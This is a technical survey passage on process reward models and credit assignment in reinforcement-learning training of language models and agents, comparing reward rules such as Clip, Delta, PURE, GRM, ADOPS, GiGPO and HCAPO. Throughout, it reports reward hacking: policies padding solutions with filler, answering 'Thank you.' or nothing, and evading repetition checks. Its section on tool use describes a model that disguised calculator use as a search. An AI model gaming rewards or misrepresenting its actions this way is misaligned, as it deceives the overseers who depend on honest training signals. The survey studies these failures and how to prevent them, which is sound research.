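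Step rewards may also improve the reasoning itself. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on answers alone can leave a model with reasoning that has little influence on its answer and doesn't help a reader verify it. Adding a reward for verifiability and influence on the answer improved both without lowering accuracy. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to reward reasoning without a PRM. A program extracts individual claims from the reasoning, checks them against known facts, and adds the result to the reward for a correct answer. This removes the learned grader that other policies exploited, but it works only where someone already knows which claims are true.

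There is little evidence from larger models. The largest models in these training comparisons had 7 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's negative verdict came from a project whose main model had 671 billion. Gao and colleagues tested six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using corrections called Clip and Delta to limit how much reward the steps could add. Adding the corrected scores to the outcome reward improved nearly every result, but the strongest model had little left to gain. Its accuracy on MATH, when it always chose the likeliest next token, rose from 83.30 to 83.38 per cent.

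## Ways to keep step rewards from being exploited

The policy that filled its solutions with single words and an emoji benefited because nothing limited its total reward and the PRM gave points to steps that contributed nothing to the solution. Developers can limit the total by changing how they turn scores into rewards, and the limit holds however inaccurate the PRM is. But if the PRM gives a wrong step 0.9, a bounded reward can still favour that step.

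### What five rules pay for one solution

Suppose again that a PRM scores the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. If the policy then adds three filler steps at the end, each scoring 0.9, the summed reward rises from 2.90 to 5.60.

Gao and colleagues, who trained the padding policy, proposed two replacements, Clip and Delta. Clip gives a step zero reward if its score is at or above a threshold, and a negative reward equal to the shortfall if it is below. With a threshold of 0.8, only the step that scored 0.3 gets a nonzero reward, which is −0.5.

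Delta pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step earns nothing, because the reward for a correct answer already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. If a solution has k steps with scores p₁, p₂ and so on, the total is

(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + … + (pₖ₋₂ − pₖ₋₁) + pₖ₋₁ + 0 = p₁

With Delta, every score except the first cancels, so the total can't exceed 1, however long the solution. Rewards based on a potential cancel in much the same way, but their total depends only on the starting state, while Delta's depends on the first step the policy writes. The theorem about potentials therefore doesn't apply to Delta.

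Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, defines a step's value as the lowest score from that step on, rather than the sum of those scores. In its exact form, only the lowest-scoring step contributes to the reward. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts a solution's mean step score from each step's score.

| Rule | Payment for each of the four steps | Total | Total with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
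| Sum | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | 2.90 | 5.60 |
| Clip, threshold 0.8 | 0, 0, −0.5, 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Delta | 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PURE | 0, 0, 0.3, 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GRM | 0.175, 0.075, −0.425, 0.175 | 0 | 0 |

Only summation pays more for the padded solution. The totals don't show which steps the policy will learn to repeat, however, because training usually credits each step with the rewards from that step on. Without the filler, those credits are:

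| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.90 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Clip, threshold 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| PURE | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| GRM | 0 | −0.175 | −0.25 | 0.175 |

Under summation, the weak third step gets more credit than the good step after it, only because it came earlier. Delta credits each step except the last with its own score. PURE gives the worst step and every step before it the same low credit, and gives later steps no credit.

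The second table also shows a weakness in Delta. The fourth step earns nothing when it is last but 0.9 once a filler step follows it, so a policy about to finish still gains a little by writing one more step. Adding more filler doesn't raise that credit further. Applying Clip before Delta removes the incentive, because a filler step that scores above the threshold then earns 0, the same as a last step.

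### Training with Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with each rule, plus a reward of 5 for a correct answer. They measured accuracy on MATH both with the model always choosing the most likely next token and with it sampling from its probabilities.

| Reward | Likeliest token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With summed scores, after one pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
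| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both rules prevented the collapse, but they added much less to what the model learned from correct answers alone. Gao and colleagues trained six models with Clip and Delta combined. Compared with training on correct answers only, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when the models always chose the most likely token. With sampling, every model improved, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The test has 5,000 problems, so chance alone could produce many of the individual differences, but it is less likely to explain why all six models improved with sampling.

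Simpler remedies did worse. Filler can still raise the total if the scores are divided by the number of steps, because it can raise the mean. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step deters only filler that scores less than the penalty. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a correct solution often enough, both rules scored the repetitive version higher. They also tried rescaling the scores to a standard range, but the model fell from 29.66 per cent after two passes through the data to 12.36 per cent by the fifth.

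Clip limits how much reward steps can add, but not how much they can subtract. With a threshold of 0.8, seven steps that each scored 0 would subtract 5.6 from the total reward, more than a correct answer adds. Training with a harsh enough grader could therefore lead a policy to write as little as possible.

### Paying for the weakest step

Cheng and colleagues took the idea for PURE from search, where developers often rank finished solutions by their lowest step score. To use it in training without rewriting the rest of their program, they multiplied each score by a weight proportional to

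exp(−score / T)

where the weights add up to 1 and T is a setting called the temperature. Low scores get large weights. With T = 0.1, the value they used, the example solution earns 0.306 without filler and 0.311 with it, close to the exact minimum of 0.30. With T = 1, it earns 0.66 without filler and 0.75 with it, so padding pays again. In a comparison of three temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.1 gave an average accuracy of 45.6 per cent, against 42.8 per cent for both 0.01 and 1.

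The main experiments used a PRM, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, on about 8,000 problems from MATH. One version of the reward used only the PRM, another used only correct answers, and a mixed version used the PRM on every problem and correct answers on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for the best saved version of each model.

| Model | Before training | PRM only | Correct answers only | Mixed |
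|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25 when scores were summed, even in the mixed version. Runs that used PURE and the PRM matched the accuracy of the run rewarded for correct answers in about 30 per cent of the steps.

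The size of the final improvement is less certain. Of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 5.0-point lead in the mixed version, 4.5 points come from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 questions. It scored 82.5 per cent there against 60.0, a difference of nine questions. Qwen2.5-7B's lead of 3.8 points is more convincing because it is spread over four of the five benchmarks.

PURE delayed reward hacking but did not stop it when the PRM supplied the only reward. In one such run, the reward for correct answers, which the researchers recorded but did not use, dropped sharply at training step 270 while the PRM's reward kept rising. Policies trained this way ended up answering with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores each step without information about whether another follows, so it gave these answers high scores, much as the Qwen PRM gave full marks to a lone opening sentence.

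Another exploit came from the average that the method subtracts to get advantages. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average once per step, solutions with more steps had more subtracted in total. The program used blank lines to separate steps, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and a whole solution counted as one step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by averaging over tokens instead, without changing the PRM.

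### A collapse within five steps

Including answer correctness in the reward doesn't guarantee stable training either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixed reward with the PRM's share doubled. Up to step 360, the only long, repetitive solutions were wrong ones. At step 361, the answer checker began to accept solutions that reached the right answer but were highly repetitive or ran into the length limit. By step 365, accuracy and reward had dropped sharply.

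Cheng and colleagues blame these falsely rewarded solutions for ruining the policy, which took only five updates, one per training step. The outcome reward was at fault here because it checked the answer and ignored the text around it. The PRM could in principle have penalized the repetition, but its training data contained no examples of it.

The timing supports this explanation, though the evidence comes from one run with an unusual weighting. The researchers also tried giving repetitive solutions no reward, but this "does not help much". Their test for repetition looked for identical stretches of text, and the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms.

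### Rewards that keep right answers on top

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) adapted two methods, GRM and Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), to ensure that a right answer earns more than a wrong one, which a bound on step rewards doesn't ensure by itself. GRM makes the step rewards of every complete solution sum to zero, so only the answer affects the total.

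ADOPS adjusts a solution's step scores according to whether its answer is right. It compares the total of those scores with a benchmark, M, taken from the best attempts that start at the same point. If the answer is right and the total is below M, ADOPS raises the total to M. If the answer is wrong and the total is M + 1 or more, ADOPS cuts it to just under M + 1. A right answer also earns an additional 1, so every right answer ends with at least M + 1 and every wrong answer with less.

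Suppose M is 2.90. A short correct solution with a step total of 1.70 rises to 2.90, and the reward for its answer brings it to 3.90. A padded wrong solution with a step total of 5.60 falls to just under 3.90.

Forbes and colleagues tested the rules on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. Each line of a solution is labeled 1 if good and −1 if poor. They counted a right solution as misranked if another solution to the same question had a higher total reward, and a wrong solution as misranked if no other solution did.

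| Reward | Right, but below the top | Wrong, but at the top | All misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected sum | 44.8% | 3.2% | 48.0% |
| Delta | 0.6% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under summation, the 48 per cent includes short right solutions that were misranked because a longer right solution beat them, so it isn't the rate at which wrong solutions beat right ones. The share of wrong answers among the solutions at the top is more telling, at 3.2 out of 10.6, or 30 per cent.

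Delta's result needs similar care. Hardly any right solutions fell below the top, so most of the wrong ones at the top must have tied with right solutions or belonged to questions with few or no right solutions. Delta's effect also depends on the weights. With labels of 1 and −1, a wrong solution with a good first line gets 1 under Delta, and a right solution with a poor first line gets −1 + 1 = 0. Gao and colleagues used scores between 0 and 1 and gave 5 for a correct answer, so a wrong solution gets at most 1 and a right one at least 5.

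The zeros for GRM and ADOPS follow from their formulas, so they were almost certain whatever the dataset contained. The test used finished solutions and involved no training. It shows that summed step scores often favour the wrong solution, but it doesn't show that a policy trained with either correction would learn as fast as one trained on answers alone, let alone faster.

### What guidance is left when scores sum to zero

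Ordinary GRPO gives each attempt one number. With GRM, that number would be the outcome reward alone, so the PRM would have no influence, even on hard problems where every attempt fails and step scores should help most.

Training still provides some guidance about individual steps if it credits each step with the rewards from that step on. In the example, the weak third step gets the lowest credit, −0.25. But the first step always gets 0, whatever its score, because its credit is the total for the whole solution. The filler also affects credit again. It raises the mean to 0.80, so the fourth step and the three filler steps earn 0.1 each, and the fourth step's credit rises from 0.175 to 0.4. Two complete solutions may therefore get the same total reward while the credit for steps within them still favours padding. Forbes and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same, but their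 proof doesn't establish how a policy would behave during training before it reaches that point.

ADOPS keeps more of the step scores. Wrong solutions below the limit keep their original totals, so a policy that never succeeds can still learn to prefer some failures to others. It can also learn to pad its failures, because adding filler to a wrong solution raises the total until it reaches the limit.

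*VeriGate* uses the PRM's step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails. If any attempt succeeds, training uses only the correct answers. A wrong attempt can therefore never score higher than a right one in the same group, and the PRM provides guidance where the outcome reward provides none. But on the hardest problems, no other signal offsets the PRM's errors.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested several PRMs under this arrangement, crediting each step with only its own score. Training with the Qwen PRM raised the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 59.2 to 63.3 per cent, and training with the paper's own PRM raised it 2.1 points higher. Only the paper's PRM substantially improved on ordinary GRPO, so protecting the outcome reward at best made the other PRMs safe to use without making them useful.

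### A bounded reward can still be wrong

Suppose the step that scored 0.3 was correct but unusual, and the grader gave 0.9 to a mistake that another attempt made at the same point. The table compares the two attempts' step rewards.

| Rule | Correct step, scored 0.3 | Mistake, scored 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.90 | 3.50 |
| Clip, threshold 0.8 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PURE | 0.30 | 0.80 |
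| GRM | 0 | 0 |

Sum, Clip and PURE give the attempt with the mistake a higher total. Delta and GRM give the attempts equal totals but credit the mistaken step more than the correct one. A large enough reward for the right answer can reverse the order of the totals, but only if the policy sometimes reaches that answer and a checker can recognize it.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much PURE depends on its grader. The experiment reused PURE's program and settings with two PRMs built on the same language model and trained on the same solutions from PRM800K. One PRM learned from the human labels, and the other learned without labels, from the probabilities that a language model assigned to each possible position of the first mistake.

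With the PRM trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after several hundred. When the only reward came from the PRM trained without human labels, both models completed training without signs of reward hacking. The 1.5B model reached 73.5 per cent on 500 MATH problems, compared with 70.0 per cent when trained on correct answers. A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually exploited both PRMs.

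When used to pick the best of eight solutions, the labelled PRM chose a correct answer 60.0 per cent of the time and the other PRM 60.1 per cent, so this ordinary test would not have predicted that one would be so much harder to exploit. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained the difference. Since PURE applied the same bound to both, it must come from which mistakes each PRM made and how easily a policy could find them.

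### Retraining the grader alongside the policy

Cheng and colleagues suggest repeatedly retraining the PRM on the policy's latest solutions, which could correct some of the errors that a frozen PRM would keep making.

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison. Its grader reads a solution in slices of about 320 tokens and judges whether each is sound. The policy's reward is the share of slices judged sound, plus 1 for a correct answer, so padding can add at most 1. The grader earns a reward for distinguishing the policy's slices from reference slices and for verdicts that match whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems from two years.

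| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Correct answers only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| With the grader frozen | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| With the grader retrained | 61.3% | 44.3% |

Retraining the grader added 2.7 and 2.3 points, less than one extra problem out of 30, though the researchers averaged their main results over three training runs and ten rounds of testing for each. The frozen grader also helped a little and did not cause a collapse, so the experiment is stronger evidence that retraining improves guidance than that it prevents exploitation.

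*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retrains a grader so that its step scores sum to the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the fit is good, extra steps can't raise the total. But the grader learns this from past attempts, so a new kind of filler could earn reward until the next update. On three question-answering benchmarks, policies trained this way gave the exact answer 1.6 to 10.0 points more often than policies trained with a frozen PRM. We can't tell how much retraining helped, because that PRM also differed in its design and training, and Tian and colleagues didn't test a frozen version of their own grader. The lead over the best competing method was only 0.8 to 2.8 points on tests of 500 questions.

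Training a grader and a policy together creates new ways to fail. Liu and colleagues warn that the grader may drift towards approving everything. *V₁* (2026), which trains a model both to write programs and to verify them, describes another failure. If the model practises verification on pairs of wrong programs, it can write empty programs, which are easy to recognize as wrong, and collect the reward for accurate verification.

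Retraining a grader may also fail to remove a known exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studied graders that score whole responses in clinical counselling and creative writing. Retraining the grader on the exploits found so far did not prevent reward hacking, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent. Keeping the original grader and adding explicit penalties, updated as new exploits appeared, allowed longer training and produced better responses. The penalties can act only after an exploit appears in the policy's responses.

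## Crediting the turns of long-running language-model agents

An agent's turn is harder to judge than a line of algebra, which a grader can often judge from the text alone. A command that looks sensible may delete a file the agent needs 20 turns later. Many developers therefore keep a single reward for the final result and try to divide the credit among the turns. Others add rewards for actions that seem useful, such as calling a tool. Agents can exploit both approaches, but in different ways.

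### What GRPO does with a 60-turn attempt

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, based on how the attempt did compared with others at the same task. In its usual form, it divides by the spread of the group's rewards as well as subtracting their average. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the formula as

advantage of an attempt = (R − μ) / σ

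where R is the attempt's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. GRPO then updates the policy much as PPO does.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to repair a program, each lasting 60 turns, and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. In one of the failures, the agent finds the fault and writes a correct repair, but at turn 41 it overwrites a configuration file and the tests fail. Every turn in that attempt gets −0.58, including the 59 sound ones.

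Some of this blame cancels out. If the agent opens the same file with the same command in all eight attempts, that command gets two credits of 1.73 and six of −0.58, which add up to zero. But if a good idea occurs only in a failed attempt, no credit from a successful attempt offsets the blame.

Another fault, Tan and colleagues point out, is that GRPO measures every turn against the average from the start of the task. Suppose the agent has finished the repair by turn 50 of a successful attempt, and its chance of success is then 90 per cent. Before dividing by σ, GRPO credits turn 51 with 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, although that turn could raise the chance of success by at most 0.10.

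Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for one action is roughly 100 times lower than in a single-turn task. The survey cites experiments in which agents trained this way began repeating themselves. Agents can still learn a lot from uniform credit, and GRPO is a strong baseline in several of the experiments below.

### Replaying from a saved state

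Researchers were crediting earlier actions for later outcomes before they trained language-model agents. In 2019 Arjona-Medina and colleagues published RUDDER, which, as Zhang describes it, trains a network to predict the final return from the part of a run completed so far. Each step's credit is the change in this prediction. If the predicted chance of success falls from 0.60 to 0.05 at turn 41, that turn gets −0.55. Football analysts value passes in the same way. Inaccurate predictions lead to inaccurate credit.

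A more direct method is to save the states before and after a turn and compare how often continuations from each succeed. VinePPO uses such continuations to estimate values in mathematical reasoning, where the state is mostly the text written so far.

The computation required rises quickly with the number of turns. Running eight continuations from the start of each of 60 turns would take 8 × (60 + 59 + … + 1) = 14,640 turns, the equivalent of 244 complete attempts, if every continuation ended at turn 60. The average of eight pass-or-fail results can still have a standard error of 0.18, so a change of 0.05 in the chance of success from a single turn would be too small to detect reliably.

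Saving the state only every ten turns would reduce the number of turns needed to 1,680, or 28 attempts, but each block of ten turns would then share one credit. SPO, another method for reasoning, makes a similar compromise by dividing a solution between subproblems.

SCAR uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. A segment's credit is the difference it makes when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the segments. The credits add up exactly to the outcome. For 60 turns, an exact calculation would require evaluating about a billion billion combinations, so SCAR estimates the values from a sample.

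### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

Attempts at the same task sometimes reach the same state by chance, and comparing them from that point requires no extra runs. A method called GiGPO groups turns at which the agent received exactly the same observation, then compares the results that followed.

Suppose five attempts at a shopping task reach the same page of search results. In three of them the agent clicks the first product, and one of those attempts succeeds. In the other two it clicks the second product, and both succeed. The success rate from that page is therefore 0.60. Ignoring discounting and scaling, clicking the first product gets an average credit of 0.33 − 0.60 = −0.27, and clicking the second gets 1.00 − 0.60 = +0.40.

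The comparison is less reliable when agents with different histories have the same observation. For example, two agents may see the same kitchen although only one has already found the object it needs. In long tasks with varied output, such as software repair, many turns may have no match.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method called GACA that mixes the two kinds of credit:

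credit = (1 − w) × whole-attempt advantage + w × same-state advantage

The weight w is 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1, where c is the turn's surprise (how improbable its words were under the model) divided by the average surprise for the attempt. A turn of average surprise has w = 0.75. A turn with at least twice the average surprise has w = 1, so it relies entirely on the same-state comparison.

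The reasoning is that a model's uncertainty tends to be high when it is choosing between actions with different results, which is where detailed credit matters most. But uncertainty can also come from wording alone, so the supporting proof assumes that the wording of a given action can vary only to a limited extent and that different actions lead to results of different value.

The experiments used two standard benchmarks. In ALFWorld, agents carry out simulated household tasks in text, here with a limit of 50 steps. In WebShop, they search for and buy products in a simulated store, with a limit of 15. The most informative comparison trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld and varied only the mixture:

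| Credit used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole-attempt only | 85.94% |
| Same-state only | 84.60% |
| Equal mixture at every turn | 93.05% |
| w = 0.75 at every turn | 92.41% |
| GACA's weights | 96.88% |
| GACA's surprise scores, shuffled among the turns | 88.54% |

Most of the improvement came simply from combining the two credits. GACA's lead of 3.83 points over the best fixed mixture is about five of the 128 test tasks. The researchers trained one model for the main result and selected its best version using the same kind of evaluation, so some of the lead may be luck. The drop after shuffling is better evidence that it matters which turns get which weights.

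With a 7-billion-parameter model, GACA reached 98.18 per cent on ALFWorld and 83.59 per cent on WebShop. The figures for GRPO, 77.6 and 66.1 per cent, come from an earlier paper with a different set-up, which can make a large difference. GiGPO's result on ALFWorld, for example, rose from 90.8 to 95.63 per cent when other researchers tested it in an updated framework.

### Judging turns once the result is known

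Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, asks how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known. It uses the ratio

probability of the action given the outcome / probability of the action beforehand

Suppose that in a given state, an agent runs the tests first 20 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of all its runs from that state succeed. If the agent ran the tests first in half of the successful runs, the ratio of that share to its share in all runs is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Multiplying this ratio by the overall chance of success gives the chance of success after running the tests first, which is 2.5 × 30 per cent = 75 per cent.

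The original method trains a separate model to estimate an action's probability given the outcome. Tan and colleagues' HCAPO uses the agent's own language model instead. After a successful attempt, they add the final state to the prompt and score each action the agent took by how probable it now is under the model. They divide this score by the average across the attempt's turns to get the ratio. They then multiply the ratio by the discounted reward, rescale the product, and add it to GRPO's advantage.

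The average score is a rough substitute for the action's earlier probability. Opening the only door in a room might have a probability of 0.9 whether or not the model knows the outcome, so the correct ratio is 1. If the average score in the attempt is 0.45, HCAPO's ratio is 2 before the method limits it. A turn can therefore get extra credit just for being predictable.

HCAPO also helps little with the failed repair. If a failure earns a reward of 0, multiplying it by any hindsight ratio still gives 0, so turn 41 gets the same credit as the 59 sound turns. The method is better suited to finding the important turns in a success.

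Tan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a success rate of 73.8 per cent on WebShop when trained with HCAPO, compared with 66.1 with GRPO, and 91.4 per cent on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6. Spreading credit across neighbouring turns raised the ALFWorld result to 96.9 per cent. The ALFWorld gain is smaller when measured against the GRPO result in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which was 83.6 per cent for the same model. Without the spreading, HCAPO's results are close to those published for GiGPO, 90.8 per cent on ALFWorld and 75.2 on WebShop.

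Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, tested longer searches for information. Whenever their agent fills its context, it has to summarize its work, and in each summary it cites the earlier turns that supplied critical evidence. Training checks these citations against other attempts at the same question, then gives more credit to cited turns in successful attempts. Two searches count as matching if they retrieved largely the same documents.

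The table applies the rules to the group with two successes and six failures. It uses illustrative multipliers of 1.5 for an ordinary citation in a success, 2 for one that recurs in successes, and 1.5 for one that recurs in failures.

| Attempts that cite a matching turn | Credit in a success | Credit in a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| One success only | 2.60 | – |
| Two successes, no failures | 3.46 | – |
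| Both successes and failures | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| One failure only | – | −0.58 |
| Two or more failures, no successes | – | −0.87 |

This removes the bonus from searches that the agent considers important in both successful and failed runs. But sound turns in a failed run still get at least the usual blame. The method also assumes that turns contribute independently, although one search may help only because of what an earlier search found.

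Yin and colleagues tested Self-Credit on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require several searches. Compared with the strongest competing training method, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for Qwen3-32B. The test set has only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions. Self-Credit also led by 4.9 and 4.7 points on two other research benchmarks, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Two of the competing methods also shortened the agent's history, so Self-Credit's lead doesn't come just from making room for more turns.

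### When a log cannot show whether an action helped

Methods that compare logs or ask a model to judge them assume that the logs contain enough information to credit each action. Zhang proves that they may not, using two imaginary worlds that produce identical logs even though the same action helps in one and hurts in the other.

To make the example concrete, suppose an agent sees a screen that is green half the time and red half the time, but the log records only text. The agent presses "retry" when the screen is green and "reset" when it is red. Every attempt succeeds. The two worlds differ only in what would have happened if the agent had pressed the other button:

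| Screen | Recorded in the log | Other button in world 1 | Other button in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Retry, success | Reset would fail | Reset would succeed |
| Red | Reset, success | Retry would succeed | Retry would fail |

In world 1, always pressing retry would succeed every time and always pressing reset half the time, so choosing retry over reset raises the average chance of success by 0.5. In world 2, the same choice lowers it by 0.5. The logs are the same in both worlds, so collecting more of them doesn't help tell the worlds apart.

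A same-state comparison based on this text would give both buttons zero credit, since every attempt succeeded. A language model reading the log might guess correctly from its general knowledge of software, but nothing in the log could confirm the guess.

An experimenter can get the missing information by restoring the state at the red screen and pressing retry. If the retry succeeds, the agent is in world 1, and if it fails, the agent is in world 2. Zhang proves that comparing branches this way gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect when both branches start from the same state and continue with the same policy, time limit, checker and rules for chance events.

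Restoring the text by feeding the old log back to the model is not enough, because the screen is still missing and the model's internal state may differ slightly from the original. Zhang recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to see how much the results vary when the action is unchanged.

Even with a perfect restoration, the credit measured for a turn depends on which action replaces it and how the agent continues afterward. In the failed repair, a careful agent might notice the overwritten file and recover it, so turn 41 would have little effect on its success. The same turn could decide the outcome for a careless agent, and both measurements could be correct.

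Few methods deal with hidden information directly. Zhang examined 42 credit-assignment papers in full and found that 10 had a mechanism that explicitly addresses hidden information, while 19 had one that addresses limits on replay.

### Dividing an outcome and adding a reward

When the credits for an attempt add up to its outcome, a failure can't earn more than a success, but dividing the credit badly can still teach useless habits. An agent might learn to repeat an unnecessary search because its successful attempts often include one. It might also learn to influence how training divides the credit. Yin and colleagues warn that their agent could cite every turn instead of only the important ones, which would make the citations useless.

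Self-Credit's multipliers can increase the total credit for an attempt, so it doesn't divide the outcome exactly. But the multipliers are positive and don't change the sign of an advantage, so turns in a failed attempt still count against the policy even if the agent cites them.

Adding a reward for each tool call removes this protection. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each search earns 0.05. A failed attempt with 30 searches then earns 1.50, more than the 1.25 earned by a successful attempt with five. The search reward isn't potential-based, because nothing later in the episode cancels it.

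Making the bonus smaller doesn't always solve the problem in GRPO. Suppose all eight attempts fail, four after 10 searches and four after 30. With a bonus of 0.01 per search, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.3, with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The attempts with more searches get an advantage of +1, and the others get −1. With a bonus of 0.0001, the advantages are still +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. The same happens when every attempt succeeds.

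### Tools used for show, and tools not used at all

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a related behaviour in GPT-5.1, a widely used model. The model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classifies it as reward hacking. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that the model had learned to "invoke search superficially".

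These accounts do not identify which reward produced the behaviour. It may have been a bonus for tool use, but there are other possible explanations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists a behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the treatment of citations played a part. The case is therefore evidence that a model learned to use a tool for show, but not that developers rewarded it for each call.

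The behaviour continued in later models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured 11.0 cases per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4. Before looking at the GPT-5.4 results, they had used simulation to predict a rate of only 1.7 for that model. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, so a test with unrealistic tools may miss much of this kind of exploitation.

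A research agent can run a real search that has no influence on its answer. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this "tool-call hacking". The agent makes calls in the required format and earns the reward for a correct answer, but its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. A recurring sign is a narrow or repetitive pattern of calls. The paper proposes labeling retrieved evidence with identifiers and basing rewards on the evidence the agent uses, instead of on the calls alone.

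A reward meant to control tool use can teach a model to avoid tools. *S1-VL* (2026) trained a scientific model that could use tools to process images. The first reward for tool use gave full marks to attempts that made no tool calls. Calling a tool added a check on the processed image, which made another part of the reward harder to earn, so the model learned never to call one.

The developers added a bonus for calling at least one tool and removed the reward for calling none. The model then kept using tools, and its rewards during training became more stable. The bonus doesn't grow with the number of calls, so the model can't collect it repeatedly, but it still rewards one pointless call on a question that needs no tool.

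*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) takes the opposite approach, penalizing unnecessary tool calls without rewarding necessary ones. A small language model, GPT-5 Nano, reads the question and the proposed call and judges whether a competent model could answer without the call. The penalty is 0.5, and the reward for a correct answer is 1. If the full penalty applies to every unnecessary call, two such calls cancel that reward.

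This leaves no direct incentive to make extra calls, but an attempt with no calls also avoids every penalty. The model must therefore learn when it needs a tool from the reward for a correct answer alone. If the judge often mistakes necessary calls for unnecessary ones, the model may learn to avoid tools, as S1-VL did.

### Rewards for progress that the agent reports itself

Wang and colleagues reward an agent according to its own assessment of its progress. Before each action, the agent writes a short comment on how the task is going. During part of training, a positive comment earns 0.1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1. The method adds these amounts to the outcome reward and gives the total to GRPO, so every turn in an attempt still gets the same credit.

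An agent could exploit this reward by writing positive comments and taking more turns. With the reward at full strength, a failed attempt with 50 positive comments would earn 5, while a success in ten turns with positive comments throughout would earn 2. Wang and colleagues recognize that the reward isn't based on a potential and could pull the policy away from the real goal. They leave the reward out for the first 40 training steps, raise it to full strength over the next ten, keep it there for 20, and reduce it to zero by step 80.

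The schedule gives the agent little time to learn to praise itself, and the final steps depend increasingly on real success. The results also show how much the comments helped without any reward attached:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6% | 65.6% |
| With comments, but no reward for them | 92.2% | 76.6% |
| With comments and the temporary reward | 95.3% | 80.5% |

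About three-quarters of the improvement on each benchmark came from having the agent write the comments before it acted. The reward added 3.1 points on ALFWorld and 3.9 on WebShop. Those gains are in measured task success, so they did not come just from the agent describing its progress more favourably.

Such a check is less informative when the test also rewards apparent progress. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn that training and evaluation signals may share assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent that learned to exploit one of those assumptions could then improve on both measures without completing more tasks.

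## Crediting steps by an overseer's foresight instead of by later results

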